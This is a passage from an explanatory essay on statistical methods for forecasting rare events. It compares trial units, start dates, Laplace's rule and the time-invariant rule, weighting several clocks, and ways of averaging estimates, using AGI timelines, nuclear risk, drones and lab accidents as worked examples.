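where μ_X and μ_Y are the averages, σ²_X and σ²_Y the variances, and σ_XY the covariance. In Gertsbakh's example both averages are 3,000, both variances are 2 million and the covariance is minus 2 million, which gives η = 1, the plain sum.

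Vern Farewell and David Cox had already approached the problem more generally in 1979, looking for a time scale that explained "as much of the variation as possible". In one of their examples, they could measure time for each woman in a study from her own birth or from the birth of her first child. Both scales count years and differ only in their start date. With many women who had children at different ages, the data could show which scale predicted disease better.

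*Multiple Time Scales in Survival Analysis* (Duchesne, 1999) defines an ideal time scale as one on which every item has the same chance of surviving to a given reading, however it was used. Two cars with the same reading should have had the same chance of lasting that long, even if one owner drove hard for two years and the other gently for ten. *Alternative time scales and failure time models* (Duchesne and Lawless, 2000) examines the same question for equipment such as aircraft.

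Duchesne finds no obvious reason why Kordonsky's criterion should lead to an ideal scale. The square of an ideal scale is also ideal, because squaring keeps every reading in the same order, but it has a different coefficient of variation. Duchesne proves that the criterion works for an important class of cases, including machines that each run at their own steady rate. Even then, the formula can return a negative weight, which would mean that extra use makes a machine younger.

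The most serious limit for forecasters is that the method needs units with different patterns of use. If every car covered exactly 10,000 miles a year, no number of breakdowns could show whether age or mileage wears them out. In Duchesne's formulas, the uncertainty about η grows without limit as the usage rates become more alike. Human history is a single unit in which years, births and computing power have all accumulated along one path, and there is no second civilisation that used more compute in fewer years to compare it with.

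The drone example avoided this problem by assuming that crashes happen at a constant rate on the right clock. This assumption is stronger than Duchesne's, and it changes what counts as a good result. At a constant hazard, the standard deviation of the gaps between crashes is about equal to their mean, so their coefficient of variation should be near 100%. Choosing the clock with the smallest coefficient would favour one on which crashes happen at regular intervals.

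Some disputes over the trial unit could be tested by comparing many cases. Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated the rate of laboratory infections from hours worked, while Fouchier used the number of people with permission to enter. Laboratories differ in how many hours each of those people works, so if enough laboratories published both figures along with their infections, the data could show which figure better predicts infections.

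### Re-slicing should not change the answer

Sevilla and Erdil's principle is that dividing the same record into years or months should not change a forecast. It has the clearest justification, because nothing in the world depends on how long we make the intervals. But it can't help us choose between flights and years, since the time-invariant rule satisfies it with either measure of time.

The time-invariant rule also gives bad estimates when a trial can't be divided into smaller parts, as with a rocket launch. Before a new rocket's first launch, Laplace's rule with launches as trials gives a 1/2 chance of failure, which is pessimistic but possible. The time-invariant rule gives 100%, because it treats the launch as a period of continuous exposure with no earlier exposure. Launches are therefore the better unit for rockets.

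### Fix the start date from the mechanism, before calculating

The count of trials should start when the causes that could produce the event were first in place, because the event's absence before then is not evidence about how likely it was afterward. For AGI, Davidson takes this to be when serious efforts to build it began.

Causes often develop gradually, which makes it hard to choose a start date. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036, 8%, put 85% of the weight on a start in 1956 and 15% on a start in 2000, when computers about as powerful as a brain became affordable. His high estimate, 18%, put 80% on 2000. The same principle supported both dates, depending on whether the missing cause was people or machines.

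A clear start date may also leave almost no record. February 2025 is the right start date for California's definition of an AI catastrophe, but with so short a record, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior.

Choosing the start date before calculating stops forecasters from picking the one that gives the answer they want. Insurers face the same temptation. Bouska wants exposure bases that underwriters can't manipulate, because in a competitive market some underwriters understate a customer's exposure to quote a lower price.

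Forecasters usually know the record before they choose a unit or start date. They can still state the choice as a general rule, such as starting from the first serious attempt, and apply it to several events. That rule gives 1956 for AGI and 2013 for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Anyone who accepts one date and rejects the other should have a reason other than the resulting probabilities.

### Prefer a clock whose future someone can predict

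A forecast for a particular date requires an estimate of the exposure between now and then. Musa and Ackerman's engineers convert hours of running time into calendar days with a separate calculation, based on how many testers and how much computer time the project has. This conversion is fairly safe because a project manager controls both, whereas nobody controls the total exposure for AI. To extend the AGI forecast to 2100, Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11% a year until 2036 and 4% a year afterwards, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop rising. Davidson calls these forecasts crude.

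When future exposure is uncertain, the forecaster should average the probabilities, not the exposures. Suppose past exposure is 100 units, and the next ten years are equally likely to add 10 units or 400. The two cases give probabilities of 10/110, or 9%, and 400/500, or 80%, which average to 45%. Putting the average exposure of 205 units into the formula instead gives 205/305, or 67%. This estimate is too high because each extra unit raises the probability by less than the one before.

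Followed strictly, this principle would always select calendar years, because we know in advance how many will pass in any future period. But a predictable unit is of little use if the risk doesn't depend on how many units pass.

### Look back to the start

A forecaster can test a unit or start date by checking what forecast it would have produced on the first day. Davidson rejected Laplace's rule for AGI because of this test. Davidson also checks whether similar reasoning would give absurd forecasts for other technologies, and sometimes adjusts the inputs when the resulting probability looks unreasonable.

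The drone company's flight count fails this test badly. After the first 20 flights, the time-invariant rule would have given a 99.9% chance that one of the next 30,980 would kill someone. The crashes, though, were strong evidence for counting flights. The fault lies in the flat prior, which gives hardly any weight to drones that kill less than once in 100,000 flights. If experience with other small aircraft suggests a first-trial probability of one in a million, the chance of a death next year is

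32,000/(999,999 + 31,000 + 32,000) = 3.0%

instead of 51%. A forecaster who had reacted to the absurd early forecast by switching to calendar years would have abandoned the better clock and kept the bad prior.

Forecasters can misuse the test in two ways. The first is to judge the early forecast by what happened later, rather than by whether it looks absurd given what people knew at the time. Someone who lowers the prior because the event did not happen, and then lowers the estimate again for the years without it, has used the same evidence twice. The second is to keep adjusting the inputs until the answer feels right, which just returns the forecaster's original opinion.

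### When the principles disagree

For an engineered pandemic, the unit that best follows the danger is the hardest to measure.

| Unit | Does the danger follow it? | Is the past total known? | Can anyone predict it ten years ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Only if the amount of research is steady | Exactly | Exactly |
| Laboratory-years | Roughly, since laboratories vary in size | Roughly | Roughly |
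| Hours of work with dangerous viruses | Closely, if precautions are similar | Hardly at all | Poorly |

Calendar years and laboratory-years gave almost the same estimate here, so forecasters can ignore the choice between them. The choice would matter if the number of laboratories doubled. Forecasters need to decide between units only when they expect the totals to grow at different rates.

A rule that gives the same estimate for any trial unit can fail the look-back test. The time-invariant rule fails it because its early forecasts are absurdly high. A low first-trial probability passes, but it depends on the unit it was set for. When the record is short, absurd early forecasts are the worse fault, because a forecaster can convert a first-trial probability from years to months but can't use a forecast of 99%.

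The hardest choice is between a trial unit that tracks the danger and one that is easy to predict. The unit that tracks the danger is usually the better choice. A forecaster who can't predict computing power can calculate the probability under several possible growth rates and show how it changes. A forecaster who counts calendar years has no similar remedy if the danger comes from use, because the forecast stays the same whether use stops or increases a hundredfold.

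### A quick rule or researched inputs

Sevilla and Erdil offer a formula that takes a minute to apply and gives the same answer to any two people who use the same record, clock and start date. Davidson instead chooses each input separately, using comparable cases, other evidence and common sense. Sevilla and Erdil concede that methods which build in prior knowledge, such as Davidson's, are better in practice.

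For AGI by the end of 2036, counting years since 1956, the formula gives 10/80, or 12.5%, and Davidson's central first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 2.6%. The two estimates for a ten-year period would come within 10% of each other only after a record of nearly 3,000 years without AGI.

Sevilla and Erdil's formula has the advantage that nobody can adjust it to suit a conclusion once the unit and start date are settled. Davidson's method leaves more room for judgement. Davidson openly uses intuition to weight the different trial definitions, and expects other people using the same framework to reach different results. The formula is good enough for a quick estimate with a long record. With a short record, or an event that people had good reason to think rare from the beginning, its precision is misleading, and even a rough reference class is better than none. Neither method removes the need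 to choose a unit. The formula works equally well on flights and on years, and Davidson spreads weight over several units without claiming that any one is correct.

### Does ignorance justify any number?

The philosopher of science John Norton has a more basic objection to both kinds of forecast. He argues that no rule of inference applies everywhere, and that facts about the subject must justify using a particular rule. Laplace's rule suits a case where someone draws one coin from an urn containing every possible bias in equal numbers and tosses it repeatedly, but few real problems resemble that.

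One of Norton's examples is waking up in the morning. A man of 20 has woken on about 7,300 mornings in a row, and a woman of 100 on about 36,500. Laplace's rule gives him a 1 in 7,300 chance of not waking tomorrow, and gives her a 1 in 36,500 chance. The American mortality tables that Norton cites imply about 1 in 311,000 for him and 1 in 1,000 for her. The rule overstates his risk and understates hers, each by a factor of about 40, so it makes the old woman look safer than the young man.

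Norton thinks the only honest answer from someone with no relevant facts is that they can't say. But a uniform prior makes the unknown chance twice as likely to lie between 0.5 and 0.7 as between 0 and 0.1, which is a definite claim about the world. Using every possible prior at once avoids that claim, but the forecaster then learns nothing. One of those priors puts all its weight on a yearly hazard of 30%, so its estimate is still 30% after 81 years without the event, and there is an equally fixed prior for every other figure. The estimates therefore cover everything from 0 to 1 at the start and still do after any record, however long.

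This is a strong objection to treating the time-invariant rule as a neutral expression of ignorance. It has less force against Davidson, who describes the AGI estimates as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances, and supports them with facts about past technologies. But Norton also distrusts degrees of belief, because once personal opinion is allowed in, it is hard to separate from the evidence. Davidson's comparisons with past technologies are also weak support for any exact figure.

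A forecaster can partly follow Norton by keeping only the priors that some evidence supports and reporting the range of estimates they produce. With one trial per calendar year since 1956, Davidson's range of first-trial probabilities, from 1/1,000 to 1/100, gives a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036. Anyone acting on the forecast can then check whether 0.9% and 5.6% would lead to the same decision.

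## Should estimates from different units be combined?

The range of 0.9% to 5.6% for AGI uses only one trial unit, the calendar year, but several units may be defensible. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% counting years, 8% counting researcher-years and 15% counting compute. A forecaster with estimates like these can pick one, average them, report the lowest and highest, or decline to give a number.

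Using a single unit makes sense when it clearly tracks the risk better than the others. Otherwise, it amounts to being certain that the other units are wrong. Davidson instead gave each unit a weight and updated the weights based on the record.

### Weights that change with the record

Davidson explains the method with a red button whose behavior was set by a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, each press has a 1% chance. The first press is silent, which had a 20% chance after heads and a 99% chance after tails. Multiplying each chance by one-half, the probability of either coin result, gives 0.1 and 0.495. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 17% for heads and 83% for tails. The chance that the next press pops has dropped from 40.5% to 14%.

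A forecaster can treat clocks in the same way. Each clock starts with a weight that reflects how plausible it seemed before anyone saw the record. The forecaster multiplies that weight by the chance the clock gave to the event not having happened yet, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of n clear trials is

(N − 1)/(N + n − 1)

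The table applies this to AGI at the end of 2020, with a first-trial probability of 1/300 on every clock. The compute row assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 billion in 2036.

| | Initial weight | Failed trials | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | New weight | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 64 | 82% | 34% | 4.2% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 159 | 65% | 27% | 8.0% |
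| Compute | 30% | 193 | 61% | 25% | 8.9% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | – | 100% | 14% | 0% |

AGI did not arrive by 2020, so the compute clock, which had given it a 39% chance, loses more weight than the calendar clock, which had given it 18%. Averaging the forecasts with the new weights gives 5.8%, compared with 6.3% under the initial weights.

Updating the weights matters more when the starting probabilities are further apart. Davidson gives equal weights to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 a year. After 64 failures, the weight on 1/10 falls from 33% to 7%, and the forecast by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights stay equal.

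Davidson found that keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions, after at first thinking that updating them was optional. Suppose Alex gives equal weight to two theories, that a button pops on half of all presses and that it never pops. Alex must then think there is a 50% chance that the button will never pop. But if Alex never changes the weights, every press has a 25% chance of a pop, so the chance of no pop in the first three presses is 0.75³, or 42%. Three presses without a pop can't be less likely than no pop ever, and anyone who noticed the mismatch could offer Alex a set of bets on which Alex is certain to lose money. A forecaster makes the same mistake by averaging the yearly chances of AGI from several trial units with fixed weights, then multiplying the yearly chances of no AGI together.

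### Where the 8% came from

Davidson's central estimate of 8% uses the initial weights in the table, which Davidson set by intuition. One consideration was that a clock based on speculative reasoning should get less weight, which counts against compute. Another was that a clock that uses more information about the effort going into AI should get more weight, which counts in favour of compute and researcher-years. Davidson found the two about equally persuasive and weighted the three clocks equally.

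The table gives 5.8% instead of 8% because it simplifies the compute row. Davidson gave only 5 of the 30 compute points to the version shown. The other 25 went to the calculations based on brains and evolution, which give higher forecasts. The detailed result was 7.5%.

The range of 1% to 18% comes from changing several inputs at once. For the low end, Davidson used a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and weights of 50% on years, 30% on researcher-years, none on compute and 20% on AGI being impossible. For the high end, he used a first-trial probability of 1/100 and weights of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%, in the same order, mostly with late start dates. Davidson calls both ends quite extreme, since in each case every input pushes the forecast in the same direction.

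Updating the weights changed the answer very little. An equal-weighted average of the three clocks had already given Davidson 8%, with a range of 1.5% to 16%. Epoch AI presents equal weights as the main method and updating as an extension that hardly affects the result. That is true for these inputs because none of the clocks had made AGI by 2020 look nearly certain.

### Why the time-invariant rule can't be weighted

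The update needs the chance that each clock gave to the whole clean record, and the time-invariant rule has no such chance to offer. Its prior is flat over every rate from zero upwards, so the total is infinite and the height of the prior, c, can be any positive number. The chance of a clean record over an exposure of E is then

∫₀^∞ c · e^(−λE) dλ = c/E

Within one clock, the prior's arbitrary height, c, does no harm, because the forecast divides c/E_then by c/E_now and c cancels. Two clocks have separate heights, and nothing fixes their ratio. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explains that comparisons between models with such priors are undefined for this reason. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) allows improper priors for estimates within a model, but not for choosing between models.

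In the nuclear record, changing the unit sizes reverses which clock looks better. The record covers 81 calendar years and about 2.56 million warhead-years. If c is 1 on both clocks, the clean record had a probability of 1/81 on the calendar clock and 1/2,560,000 on the warhead clock, so the calendar clock looks 32,000 times better. If the same record is measured in days and in thousands of warhead-years, the probabilities become 1/29,600 and 1/2,560, and the warhead clock looks 12 times better.

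Laplace's rule has a proper prior, so the calculation at least has an answer. With years and warhead-years as trials, the chances of a clean record are 1 in 82 and 1 in 2.56 million, so if the two clocks start with equal weights, calendar years end up with 99.997% of the weight. This result comes from the absurd assumption that the first warhead had an even chance of being used within a year, so it is not evidence against counting warheads. The first-trial probabilities have to be consistent across clocks, so Davidson derived those for researcher-years and for the compute row above from the one for calendar years. Sevilla and Erdil designed their rule to spare forecasters such choices, but anyone who wants to weigh several clocks against each other still has to make them.

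### A late start escapes the penalty

A clock loses weight only for trials it counts. Suppose a forecaster gives equal initial weight to two calendar clocks for AGI. One starts in 1956 and has a first-trial probability of 1/300. The other has a first-trial probability of 1/10 and a start date that varies across the table.

| Second clock starts in | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Its weight after updating | Its forecast for 2036 | Combined forecast |
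|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 12% | 13% | 18% | 6% |
| 2000 | 31% | 27% | 36% | 13% |
| 2015 | 64% | 44% | 53% | 26% |

A later start date raises the second clock's forecast and reduces how much weight it loses, so the combined forecast more than quadruples. Davidson found the same pattern with researcher-years. A clock based on 21% yearly growth in research began with 50% of the weight, and a calendar clock had the other 50%. The research clock's weight fell to 38% when it started in 1956 but only to 48% when it started in 2000. When a compute clock started at roughly the computing power of a brain, its weight rose to 55% because so few of its trials had failed.

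A clock with a late start should not lose weight for the early years without AGI if AGI really was impossible before computers matched brains. But a forecaster who chose the late start because those years had passed without AGI has removed the evidence against the clock before doing the update. Davidson warns forecasters not to lower a clock's initial weight because it gave early success a high probability, since the update already counts that failure. Similarly, the initial weight on a late start should be no higher than someone in 1956 could have justified.

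### Which average to use

Forecasters without proper priors can average their estimates, and the choice of average can matter as much as the choice of clock. One example is a set of five estimates of the probability of a first AI catastrophe in the next year. Counting from 1956 gave 0.6% with a first-trial probability of 1/100, 1.4% with the time-invariant rule, and 2.9% with doublings of compute as the trial unit. Counting from November 2022 gave 20% with years as the unit and 36% with user-weeks.

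The arithmetic mean is the sum of the five probabilities divided by five. The median is the middle probability. To get the geometric mean of odds, the forecaster converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five estimates | 12.2% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
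| Highest raised from 36% to 72% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Lowest cut from 0.6% to 0.0006% | 12.1% | 1.3% | 2.9% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, which contributes 7.2 of its 12.2 points, and barely changes when the lowest becomes a thousand times smaller. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to very low estimates. The Samotsvety forecasters used it to combine their estimates of nuclear risk in March 2022, after dropping their highest and lowest answers. If they had included all eight, their estimate of the risk to a Londoner would have been about 3 in a million instead of 24.

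The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest estimates are, but it depends heavily on which combinations of trial unit and start date are included. Two of the five estimates use calendar years counted from 1956. Dropping the 0.6% estimate as a near-duplicate raises the median from 2.9% to 11%.

The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for cases where one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. It also shows that the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. For example, suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event a third, while the geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

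One critic of the post reported that on Metaculus, a forecasting site, medians and averages of log odds consistently beat averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions. Another gave the example of a lottery where nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a ticket look like a bargain. A third commenter pointed out that the outlier can also be right. If the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence, nine people might guess from the sequence's length, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every strain of the virus that causes COVID-19.

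These results are about people, and a person who gives an extreme forecast may have information that the others lack. But an extreme estimate from a clock reflects only its unit, start date and prior. Clocks are competing accounts of how the danger builds up, and the arithmetic mean is the right way to combine such accounts if the weights are reasonable. If an implausible estimate dominates the mean, as the 68% for nuclear war counted from 2022 would, the forecaster should lower its weight rather than change the formula.

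### A range or a single number

Some philosophers and statisticians think a forecaster in this position should report a range, such as 0.6% to 36%, instead of an average. On their view, known as imprecise probability, weak evidence justifies only a range. A single figure of 12% could come from five estimates close to 12% or from five scattered ones, and readers can't tell which, or how much one new fact would change it. The weights are also guesses, so an average can hide disagreement between the estimates and seem more precise than it is.

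A range of probabilities can describe which bets a person would accept. In an example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a person would bet on an event at odds that make money on average if its chance is above 1%, would bet against it at odds that make money on average if its chance is below 10%, and would refuse anything in between. The post argues that this person can still hold a single probability and refuse those bets because whoever offers them may know something the person doesn't. If learning what the other side knows would move the person's estimate to either 1% or 10%, with equal probability, their present probability is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%.

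The stronger reply is that people need a single number to make decisions. Suppose a government can spend $50 million on a precaution that would save $1 billion if an AI catastrophe happened next year. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of a catastrophe is above 5%. The arithmetic mean of the five estimates is above 5%, but the median is below it and the geometric mean of odds gives a chance just below it. The range of 0.6% to 36% includes 5%, so it can't settle the decision without a further rule. Preparing for the worst end of the range means treating the chance as 36%, and acting only if the whole range supports it means treating the chance as 0.6%. A government that declines to give a number and does nothing has still acted as though the chance were below 5%.

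The range is also the summary most easily distorted by a bad clock, because its ends come from the two most extreme clocks. It is still useful alongside a single estimate, because it shows which disagreements could change the decision. Here, the three estimates that count from 1956 average 1.6%, and the two that count from November 2022 average 28%. The government should buy the precaution if it gives the later start date more than about 13% of the weight.
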